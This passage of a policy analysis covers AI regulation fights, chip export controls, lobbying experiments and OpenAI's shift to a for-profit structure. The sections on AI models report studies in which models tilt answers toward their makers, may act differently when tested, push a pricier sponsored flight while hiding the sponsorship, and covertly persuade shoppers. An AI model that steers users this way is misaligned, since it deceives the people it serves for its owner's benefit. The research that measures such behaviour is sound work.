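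Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it. The new version closely follows SB 53. It drops the ban on releasing dangerous models and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. But it keeps New York's 72-hour deadline and creates an oversight office that California doesn't have. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the new version, which takes effect in January 2027. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, adds that the bill lost an audit requirement after negotiations "featuring heavy industry influence".

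Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, over the opposition of NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress. The last two had also opposed SB 53 in California. This time, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits and most duties of large developers start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

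The result is what Stigler's theory would predict when an industry splits. It doesn't show that OpenAI always wanted strict rules in Illinois. PPC Land reported that OpenAI had also testified that spring for SB 3444, the separate bill to limit developers' liability.

### Attempts to override state laws

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and systems, and with almost no federal rules to replace them. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all told the White House that they wanted federal preemption, though that does not necessarily mean they wanted it without federal rules. Anthropic opposed the ban, and Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" in *The New York Times*.

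The White House and many Republicans in Congress also wanted to stop states from regulating AI. But Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties objected to the proposed ban on state AI laws. Senators first weakened the ban by tying it to federal money, then voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That autumn, supporters tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defense bill.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and California, New York and Illinois still have their AI laws.

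OpenAI had a second plan, which it calls "reverse federalism". In May 2026, Lehane told Politico that the company wanted big states to "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard". Matching state laws give a company much of the benefit of preemption, because it can comply with them all at once, but they leave each state free to add new duties later. In June, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, would build on the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their own bipartisan draft the same week.

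By September, OpenAI wanted Congress to pass a law before it adjourned in December requiring testing, outside assessments and incident reporting, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said that less than a year earlier some of the companies now asking for regulation had been pushing to overturn most state AI laws.

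The November 2026 elections have made a ban on state AI laws without federal standards less likely. Democrats won both houses and take control in January 2027, and they will probably want substantial federal duties in return for overriding California's. Trump would still have to sign any such law. Companies could get a single set of national rules in exchange for accepting stricter ones than they faced in 2025. Lehane predicted in August that a national law would come early in 2027.

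### Chip exports

Nvidia has the clearest commercial interest of any company discussed here because export controls reduce its sales. The first major rule, in October 2022, required a license to sell chips to China if they exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed at which they exchange data. Nvidia responded with a version of its A100 chip that exchanged data more slowly and so needed no license. A year later, the US government extended the rule to cover that chip, and Nvidia designed another one for China, the H20.

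In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration extended limits on AI chip exports to most of the world. Nvidia called the rule "misguided", while Anthropic wanted it tightened. Anthropic said smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and shipments of live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these accounts as "tall tales". The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May.

The Trump administration had also blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China in April 2025, but it reversed that decision in July, after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. Nvidia then agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. Huang argued that if the sales were blocked, Chinese developers would build on Chinese chips and stop depending on American technology. Sacks made the same argument inside the White House.

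Anthropic still called strict export controls crucial in its response to the AI Action Plan that July. On December 2, its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, testified to a Senate subcommittee about competition with China (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Six days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue.

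Anthropic has its own commercial interest in limits that hold back Chinese competitors. Amazon and Microsoft also broke with Nvidia that autumn by supporting the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China. The two cloud companies would have gotten chips ahead of Chinese buyers. Congress left the act out of the defense bill.

Some of Nvidia's success hasn't lasted. Since November 19, 2026, the government has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers, even those outside China, that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. In early December, Congress was considering further limits.

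### Which cases amount to capture

Carpenter and Moss's test requires a standard of the public interest, a shift away from that standard toward the industry's interests, and industry action that plausibly caused much of the shift.

| Decision | What decides the case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | The final law was stricter than the first proposal | Fails |
| EU delay for high-risk uses | Technical standards were also late | Cannot be judged |
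| Veto of SB 1047 | Newsom's own reasons may have been enough | Cannot be judged |
| Removal of audits from SB 53 | Legislators made the cut to satisfy opponents | Passes, as weak capture |
| Rewriting of the RAISE Act | Hochul may have wanted to match California anyway | Cannot be judged |
| Ban on state AI laws | Congress rejected it | Fails |
| H20 and H200 sales to China | People disagree about what serves national security | Cannot be judged |

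SB 53 counts as a case of regulatory capture because two kinds of evidence support it that the other cases lack. The governor's own experts had recommended independent evaluation, which provides a standard that the industry did not choose but could still have argued against. A legislative committee also wrote that the audits were removed to address opposition. The capture is weak because Californians still have more information about frontier models than they would without the law.

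A serious objection even to this verdict is that Newsom, who had already vetoed one bill, might have vetoed SB 53 if it had included audits. If so, cutting them gave the public a law it would not otherwise have had. Drafts of the governor's requests to legislators could settle the question. Illinois has since passed an audit requirement, but with OpenAI's support, which Wiener did not have in 2025.

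The change in chip export policy and Nvidia's part in it are easier to establish than whether the sales did harm. If Huang is right about Chinese dependence on American technology, the sales benefited the United States as well as Nvidia, but if Anthropic is right, they helped China catch up. The government's share of the revenue and its trade talks with China also gave Trump his own reasons to allow the sales.

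## What controlled experiments show about money, access and product bias

Gavin Newsom might have vetoed SB 1047 without any pressure from companies, and no letter or draft can show what he would have done. Donation records likewise can't show how legislators would have acted without the money. Suppose that half of 100 legislators are friendly to AI companies. The friendly ones accept 40% of a company's meeting requests and the others accept 10%, whether or not it has given them money. If the company donates to 40 friendly legislators and 10 others, the recipients will accept 34% of its requests and the rest will accept 16%. The donations will seem to have more than doubled the company's access, even though they had no effect.

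If a coin toss decided which legislators received the money, each group would have about the same number of friendly legislators, so friendliness would cause almost no gap between the groups. A gap too large to be chance would then be an effect of the money. Random assignment also balances differences that the researcher never thought to measure.

### Whether donors get better access

Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, ran the first randomized field experiment on donations and legislators' behavior. They worked with CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. In summer 2013, the group emailed the offices of 191 House members, all from one party, who had not cosponsored the bill. It asked each office to meet about a dozen of the group's local members, all of whom had donated to political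 campaigns.

Kalla and Broockman grouped the offices in threes by similar voting records and districts, then randomly picked one office in each group to learn about the donations. That office received an email about "local campaign donors", while the other two received the same email about "local constituents". The donor version included no names or amounts, and no claim that anyone had given money to that particular legislator.

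The donors met the legislator or the chief of staff at 12.5% of offices, compared with 2.4% for the constituents. With other senior staff included, the figures are 18.8% (12 of 64 offices) and 5.5% (7 of 127). These counts are small, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but chance alone would produce such a gap only about once in 200 tries. The evidence for meetings with the legislators themselves is weaker (7.8% against 2.4%). Similar shares of offices offered any meeting at all (48% and 43%), so describing the group as donors mainly changed which officials attended.

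The experiment can't show whether the better meetings changed policy. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, and it never came to a vote. The experiment also can't show why the offices reacted as they did. They may have hoped for donations or assumed that donors knew more about the issue.

Kalla and Broockman expect the effect to be at least as large for rich donors. That is plausible for a start-up founder whom nobody in Congress knows. A company like Meta, with its own lobbyists, probably gets senior meetings already, so a donation may add less. Still, the result makes it more believable that super PACs gain something by spending on safe seats.

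In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez tested whether local officials in five US states complied with requests for public records, and found no evidence that donors had better access. Officials generally have a legal duty to answer such requests, whereas legislators can refuse meetings, so donors may still find it easier to get meetings with legislators.

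### Whether readers discount company-funded research

Disclosing who paid for a study helps readers only if they take the funding into account. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, sent summaries of invented drug trials to 503 internal medicine specialists, of whom 269 took part. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and what its summary disclosed about funding.

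The physicians trusted rigorous trials more, but they marked down company-funded trials regardless of rigor. They were half as willing to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial as after one funded by the US National Institutes of Health. However, they knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding, according to *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a blog post from NEJM, which published the study. Some may have paid more attention to the funding than they normally would.

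Readers who don't know the purpose of the experiment seem to react less to funding disclosures. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) told Dutch psychiatrists only that the survey was about how they evaluate research. The 395 who completed it rated an invented trial's credibility at 4.64 out of 10 if the summary disclosed company funding and 4.76 if it didn't, a difference that chance could easily explain. When asked directly, they agreed strongly (8 out of 10 on average) that a drug company can influence a study's results, but they apparently didn't apply that belief to the invented trial. A trial with general practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, also found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on readers' confidence.

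Economics is closer to technology research than drug trials are. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, asked economists and members of the American public how much they believed a finding. They then told the respondents about a randomly chosen conflict of interest and asked how it changed their view. Trust in the finding fell by 28% on average.

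The size of a payment mattered little. A $10,000 consulting fee lowered trust by 37%, and a $1 million fee lowered it by 44%. Control over data could matter more. When a company supplied the data and kept the right to review the paper, trust fell by 52%, but when it gave up that right, trust rose by 12%. AI companies hold the records of how people use their chatbots, so a company that wants the public to believe outside research based on those records has good reason to give up any right to review it. The percentages probably overstate the effects in everyday reading, because asking people how a conflict of interest changes their trust suggests to them that it should.

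It is also unclear how much distrust company funding deserves. Barrios and colleagues combined reviews of medical research and found that company-sponsored studies were 1.4 times more likely than others to report significant results favoring the sponsor. The gap was very large among observational studies and much smaller among randomized trials. The physicians in Kesselheim's study may therefore have distrusted the rigorous company trials too much.

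None of these experiments used AI papers. AI researchers may react differently, since many see a job at a leading company as a sign of quality.

### Whether AI models protect their makers

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether AI models go easier on bad news about the company that made them. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven companies, mostly from *The New York Times* and links posted on the technology site Hacker News, and questioned 21 models, three from each company, about the stories.

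Finke and Casper used the same 25 question templates for every company and changed only the story and the names. The questions included whether the story was a reason to regulate the company more and whether it was grounds for a boycott. Each model answered as many questions about its own maker as about the others. AI judges from the same seven companies scored how favorable each answer was, from 1 to 5, without being told which model had written it. The judges showed no detectable bias toward their own makers.

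Simply averaging the scores would be misleading, because some companies have worse scandals and some models score every company more generously. Suppose other companies' models give stories about company A an average of 2.5 and the remaining stories 3.0, while A's own model gives them 3.1 and 3.0. A's model favors A by 0.6 points, because it scores A's stories 0.1 points higher than the rest, while an impartial model would have scored them 0.5 points lower. Its averages alone would make it look nearly neutral. Finke and Casper's statistical model makes this kind of correction for every AI model, story, question and judge.

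They report the result on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means a company's models are as positive as possible about that company and as negative as possible about everyone else. The 0.6 points in the example would be 0.15 on this scale.

| Company | Favoritism toward itself | Equivalent on the five-point scale | Clear evidence of favoritism |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.59 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.33 | Yes |
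| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.19 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | 0.02 | No |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.01 | No |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.04 | No |

A user would probably not notice a tilt of 0.14 points in one conversation, but it could matter across millions. At all four companies whose models showed clear favoritism, the newest and most capable model showed the least. Companies may be correcting the problem, or newer models may be better at detecting tests and showing less bias during them.

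A keyword search suggested that 22% of the answers Anthropic's models gave about Anthropic included doubts that the story was genuine, compared with 9% of their answers about other companies. Some of the stories were too recent to be in the models' training data, but adjusting for that hardly changed the result. Only two models, both versions of Claude, sometimes disclosed without being asked that their maker had an interest in the answer. Finke and Casper suggest that developers should train models to do this. The scores for DeepSeek and Alibaba are less certain to hold for other news, since there were at most 15 stories about each company.

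The experiment doesn't show why the favoritism exists. A company might have deliberately trained the model to show it, or it might be a side effect, for example of training on employees' favorable writing about their employer. Finke and Casper also consider a third possibility, that a model developed its own goal of protecting its maker.

The paper cites Anthropic's published guidelines, which ask Claude to be careful about harm to the company's reputation. This is weak evidence of intentional bias, because the passage is about harm from Claude's own actions, and the same document says Claude should not privilege Anthropic's interests when helping users. The evidence that someone at xAI once tilted Grok's answers is stronger. In February 2025, the company's head of engineering acknowledged a change to Grok's instructions that blocked sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading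 misinformation. But that written instruction doesn't explain how the models in this experiment came to favor xAI.

Finke and Casper controlled the stories and the questions but not the training. To find the cause, a company could train two versions of a model, one without the suspected material, and repeat the test.

### Advertising in chatbots

Advertising gives a chatbot's owner a direct reason to steer its answers, and OpenAI has begun to put advertisements in ChatGPT. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 models would respond if their owner suggested favoring certain airlines. Each model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much. The researchers chose the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's existing bias toward a particular airline could not explain the results.

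Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to users who seemed poor (49%). When the researchers told the models to act only in the customer's interest, many complied at least partly, but GPT-5.1 often recommended the sponsored flight even more.

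In a second test, the user had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor. The models often brought up a sponsored flight anyway, and when they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. They didn't state false facts about either flight.

These rates describe how models respond to one kind of instruction, and they may not match how any company's product behaves. They may also be unstable. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight test and found that GPT-4o chose the sponsored flight 45% of the time, compared with the 71% the paper inferred from the original study's statistical model.

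*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments on how such steering affects people. In them, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a catalog of 5,495, using either a search page or a chatbot. A random fifth of the books counted as sponsored, so people choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. The last column of the table shows how accurately people identified the promoted books on average, with anyone who noticed no bias scored as zero.

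| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

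Switching from search to chat made little difference by itself to how often people chose sponsored books, but telling the chatbot to persuade them had a large effect. People were especially likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot raised doubts about the others or described them flatly. Regulators could miss this method if they looked only for exaggerated praise of the sponsor.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels may not protect consumers, but their evidence for this is weaker than for their other findings. They tested the labeled and unlabeled versions of the persuasive chatbot in separate experiments about two weeks apart, so participants were not randomly assigned to see labels. The difference of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant, but labels could still have a modest benefit.

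The stakes were also low. About two-thirds of participants said they would rather have a dollar than the book they had just chosen. People are probably easy to steer when they care so little about a choice, and they might resist more when choosing a laptop or a loan.

Covert persuasion can also fail. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot argued one side of the debate over universal basic income whenever the subject came up. In an experiment with 3,160 people, eight weeks of this had little effect on participants' views. Covert steering may have worked better on shoppers choosing among unfamiliar books because they depended on the chatbot for nearly everything they knew about the books.

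### Funding and lobbying

These experiments test parts of the process, such as whether donors get meetings. None randomized company funding of AI research or lobbying on an AI bill, so they don't test whether a grant changes a lab's direction or a lobbyist changes a law.

A company that gives universities free computing time could run a funding experiment cheaply. Reviewers would identify applications of equal merit, the company would choose among them by lottery, and outsiders would compare what the winners and losers studied over the next five years. Unlike Yue's comparison of researchers with two jobs, this experiment would show which projects people dropped after receiving company support.

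Researchers can also run experiments on lobbying. Kalla and Broockman cite a 2009 field experiment by Daniel Bergan that measured how an email campaign by ordinary citizens affected legislators' votes. A trade group could give briefings and draft amendments to a random half of the offices on a committee. To test Hall and Deardorff's theory, researchers would record the number of amendments each office wrote as well as its votes. Offices share information, so some of the help would reach the other half and make the effect look smaller. A company would also be reluctant to forgo lobbying half a committee on a bill it cared about, so the first such experiments would probably involve minor bills.

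## How OpenAI changed from a nonprofit to a for-profit company

OpenAI produced documents at almost every stage of its change from a charity to a business, including its founding papers, its terms for investors and its agreements with two state attorneys general. Comparing them shows which promises OpenAI dropped as it needed more money, although nobody can test the effect of investors by randomly assigning them to AI labs.

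### The founding promises

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) described its goal as advancing AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Its backers pledged $1 billion, but according to OpenAI (2024), it received $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk, and at least $100 million in cloud computing credits and discounts.

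OpenAI's legally binding promises were in its certificate of incorporation, which it included in its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry. Under the certificate, OpenAI "is not organized for the private gain of any person", and its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes. If OpenAI closed, its remaining assets would have to go to another charity or to a government. It could not issue shares, so it had no owners to overrule its directors, who could elect and remove one another under its early bylaws.

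These terms still allowed OpenAI to own a business, or to sell an asset if it got a fair price and spent the proceeds on its purpose. Later disputes were therefore partly about price and partly about whether a charity with OpenAI's purpose could give up control of its technology at any price.

In 2018, OpenAI published a Charter, a short statement of principles, which declared that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." The Charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. It also included an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise was never easy to enforce, because OpenAI itself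 would judge whether a rival qualified. OpenAI also said in the Charter that it would need substantial resources and expected to publish less of its research in future.

### The capped-profit company

By 2019, OpenAI thought it needed about $10 billion to build AGI, far more than it could raise in donations. That March, OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money and give staff a financial stake. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and each investor or employee could earn returns only up to a cap. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

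OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Someone who put in $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion, as TechCrunch calculated at the time. If that stake grew to $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. The cap would affect investors only if OpenAI succeeded on a scale that few companies ever reach. It was meant for that case, since AGI might be worth far more than any earlier product.

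Later investors negotiated their own caps, which OpenAI had expected to be lower. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post on an online forum, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". But in 2023, before OpenAI decided to abolish the caps, *The Economist* reported that a rule change would raise the first investors' cap by 20% a year from 2025, doubling it about every four years.

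Other terms protected the mission from the people who stood to profit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake at one time, and only directors without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake.

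OpenAI had about 100 employees at the time and planned to concentrate on research, "not commercial products". In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion and became the preferred partner for selling any technology OpenAI built short of AGI. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that the company had "the option but not the obligation" to license its technology. OpenAI says it had to show by 2020 that it could earn revenue to raise more capital, "so we built our first product". This account is unusually direct evidence that investors' expectations changed what a lab worked on. OpenAI adds that it also learned from the product how safety problems in the real world differ from those in the laboratory.

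OpenAI first took investors' money in 2019, but the mission statement in its tax filing for that year still described its goal as unconstrained by financial return (Fortune, 2026).

### The 2023 board crisis

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The four directors who made the decision were Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They also removed Brockman as the board's chair, and he resigned from the company.

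Altman returned within five days. Microsoft had offered jobs to him, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move there. Sutskever, who had voted for the removal, signed it too. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair.

Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board, which learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the old directors had lost trust in Altman. It did not find that they had fired him over product safety or the company's finances, and it judged that his conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI released only a summary of the findings.

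The directors had the legal power to fire Altman, but they could not make the staff stay, and without the staff and Microsoft's computers they would have controlled very little. Money may explain part of the revolt, because employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Many may also have been loyal to Altman, or angry that the board had barely explained its decision. The letter does not show which reason mattered most. Whatever the reason, any later board would know that it could lose the company by firing its chief executive.

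### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hold shares and fund charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said that investors providing such large sums needed "conventional equity" and a less unusual corporate structure.

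Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, saw "red flags" in its plan for a public benefit corporation (PBC), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He worried that a rich nonprofit on the side would leave the PBC free to become a normal company. In April 2025, Not For Private Gain, a campaign whose organizers included a former OpenAI employee, made a legal case to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its *An Open Letter* argued that OpenAI's legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, not to build AGI. The letter concluded that the nonprofit's control over AGI was part of that purpose and could not be exchanged for money.

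On May 5, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Taylor attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. OpenAI still planned to remove the profit caps. In a letter to staff, Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

These events are better evidence of influence than most of the cases in AI legislation, because OpenAI had published its plans before the attorneys general intervened. The opposing pressure, OpenAI's need for capital, is equally well documented. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, reportedly made a $22.5 billion investment conditional on the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). Investors got ordinary shares, and the attorneys general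 kept the nonprofit in formal control.

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on October 28, 2025, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The table compares the three structures. The December 2024 stake and the nonprofit's earlier 2% share are press estimates that Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) collected.

| | 2019 company | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
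|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the business | The nonprofit's board has final control | The PBC's board | The PBC's board, which the nonprofit appoints |
| If profit and mission conflict | Mission comes first | Directors balance them | Mission alone on safety and security, otherwise balance |
| Investors' returns | Capped | No cap | No cap |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus everything above the caps | Shares worth about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more |
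| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right | No special right beyond safety decisions |

The change in the last row also affected Microsoft. Microsoft's earlier license excluded AGI, so OpenAI could have declined to sell AGI at all. Under the new deal, Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including models that an expert panel has confirmed as AGI (Fortune, 2025).

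### What replaced the profit cap

With ordinary shares, the early investor whose $10 million became $3 billion keeps all $3 billion. The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns a share of the whole company instead. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the stakes at closing as 26% for the Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft, and 47% for staff and other investors.

Whether the nonprofit gained from the restructuring depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps had let investors and staff take $1 trillion in total, leaving aside the nonprofit's reported 2%. At the company's 2025 value of about $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old structure, while its 26% stake is worth $130 billion. At about $1.35 trillion, it would receive the same amount under either structure, roughly $350 billion. At $5 trillion, it would have received $4 trillion under the caps, compared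 with $1.3 trillion from its shares.

The exchange therefore left the charity better off if OpenAI became only a very successful company, but worse off if it achieved the extraordinary success that the cap was designed for. OpenAI has never published the caps, so outsiders cannot calculate the break-even point. Issuing new shares can also reduce the charity's 26% stake.

The nonprofit also received a warrant, which is a right to obtain shares later. It pays only if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, and it pays more the further the price rises above that level. OpenAI has described the extra shares as "significant" without giving a number. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards the nonprofit for choosing speed over caution. This concern is partly justified because the warrant rewards growth. But by OpenAI's description, only the price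 at the end of the 15 years counts, so the warrant would pay nothing if the price reached the target early and a disaster then brought it back below.

### The California memorandum

The day before the deal closed, California Attorney General Rob Bonta signed a memorandum with OpenAI (California Attorney General, 2025). He agreed not to object to the recapitalization (clause 22), and OpenAI made commitments in return. Many clauses cover what the PBC will do, but only the attorney general and the nonprofit are parties to the memorandum. If the PBC broke one of these clauses, the attorney general's complaint under the memorandum would be against the nonprofit, which would have to use its control of the PBC to fix the breach.

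**Class N stock (clauses 2 and 7).** The nonprofit controls the PBC through a special class of shares called Class N common stock. These shares carry the "sole power and authority" to appoint the PBC's directors. They also carry the power to remove directors, but that power is not described as sole. According to Not For Private Gain, which read the PBC's certificate of incorporation, shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote. The other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board this way in any twelve months. As long as the Foundation owns 26% of the shares and votes against a removal, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote for it. The Foundation would then choose the replacements.

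The PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its stated mission or governance guidelines, to sell the company or its material assets, to issue more Class N stock, and to create most kinds of new shares that carry a vote on directors. These rights are legally binding and separate from the 26% stake. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) points out that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board.

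Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) normally balance shareholders' financial interests with other interests, but clause 8 of the memorandum requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. This is the most demanding duty in the memorandum, which does not fully define "safety and security issues" but includes everything the Safety and Security Committee does. For example, if the PBC wanted to release a chatbot for teenagers a month early, the directors could consider the extra revenue only if they classed the release as a product decision rather than a safety issue. Pricing, advertising and lobbying would normally be treated as product matters.

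Clauses 9 to 11 cover the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board. The PBC had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, but no clause sets a level of danger at which it must do so. Its authority comes partly from a September 2024 board resolution that was not public when the deal closed. OpenAI must warn the attorney general before making any material change to that authority, but doesn't need permission. The chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

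**Directors (clauses 14, 15 and 21).** At closing, the nonprofit had eight directors, and all except Kolter also served on the PBC's board. Within a year, at least one more had to serve only the nonprofit. That deadline is firm, but the rule still allows six of eight directors to sit on both boards. Most PBC directors must be independent, meaning they are not managers or employees and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The PBC's board decides who meets this standard. Directors on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties from the PBC's compliance chief and outside lawyers.

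Under clauses 19 and 20, the nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the PBC's mission, a material cut in the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days don't begin until the notice contains all the material facts. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. The notice period gives the state time to go to court, but it doesn't give the state the power to veto these actions.

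The remaining commitments vary in strength.

| Clause | Commitment | How firmly it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep both headquarters in California | Subject to the boards' legal duties and the mission |
| 3 | The PBC has the same mission as the nonprofit | Firm while the nonprofit must approve any change |
| 4 | Publish the 2018 Charter | Requires publication, but does not write the promise to help a rival into the PBC's certificate |
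| 5 and 6 | Nonprofit directors serve the mission and the public | Firm, and already required by charity law |
| 12 | Continue to reduce risks to teenagers and others | No standard to meet |
| 13 | The PBC gives the nonprofit models, research and staff time without charge | Firm within reason, and the nonprofit's board settles disagreements |
| 16 | Conflict-of-interest policies and independent board committees | Committees are a firm duty, but OpenAI writes the policies |
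| 17 | Report publicly on the mission at least once a year | Firm duty, but OpenAI chooses how to measure progress |
| 18 | Meet the attorney general's office, quarterly for PBC managers and twice a year for nonprofit directors | Firm duty to be available, with no duty to publish what they discuss |

The San Francisco Superior Court would settle any dispute over the agreement (clause 24). The agreement lists no penalties, so a judge would have to decide the consequences of a breach. It ends only if both parties consent in writing (clause 27). Its terms apply only to those parties (clause 23), and it gives the public no right to enforce them. Bonta's promise not to object depends on the accuracy of what OpenAI told his office, and he kept all his other legal rights (clauses 22 and 28).

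The nonprofit's board could end much of this control on its own by giving up the nonprofit's Class N stock, a decision clause 2 leaves to the board. Clauses 2 and 7 apply only while the nonprofit holds that stock, so the appointments, the nonprofit's power to remove directors and the written approvals would end. The mission-only rule, the committee's powers and the annual reports are not tied to the stock. But if PBC directors ignored the committee, the nonprofit could no longer replace them and would have to rely on its contracts or on the attorney general.

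Clause 19 doesn't explicitly mention giving up the stock, but doing so would probably count as a change of control and require 21 days' notice. The directors would also need to show that the decision served the mission, because their duties under charity law would continue.

### Delaware's terms

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so the state's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, represents the people it is supposed to benefit. Those people are all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings opened her review of the recapitalization in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to analyze it.

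Delaware's conditions on control and safety match California's almost word for word, including the mission-only rule, the committee's power to halt releases, and two nonprofit-only directors within a year. Delaware's summary goes slightly further on the Charter, because it has the PBC "using the principles" in it, while California's clause mainly requires the PBC to publish it. Not For Private Gain compares the two states' documents and finds Delaware counterparts for the independent majority, annual reports, regular meetings, 21-day notices and training. The promise to stay in California has no Delaware counterpart.

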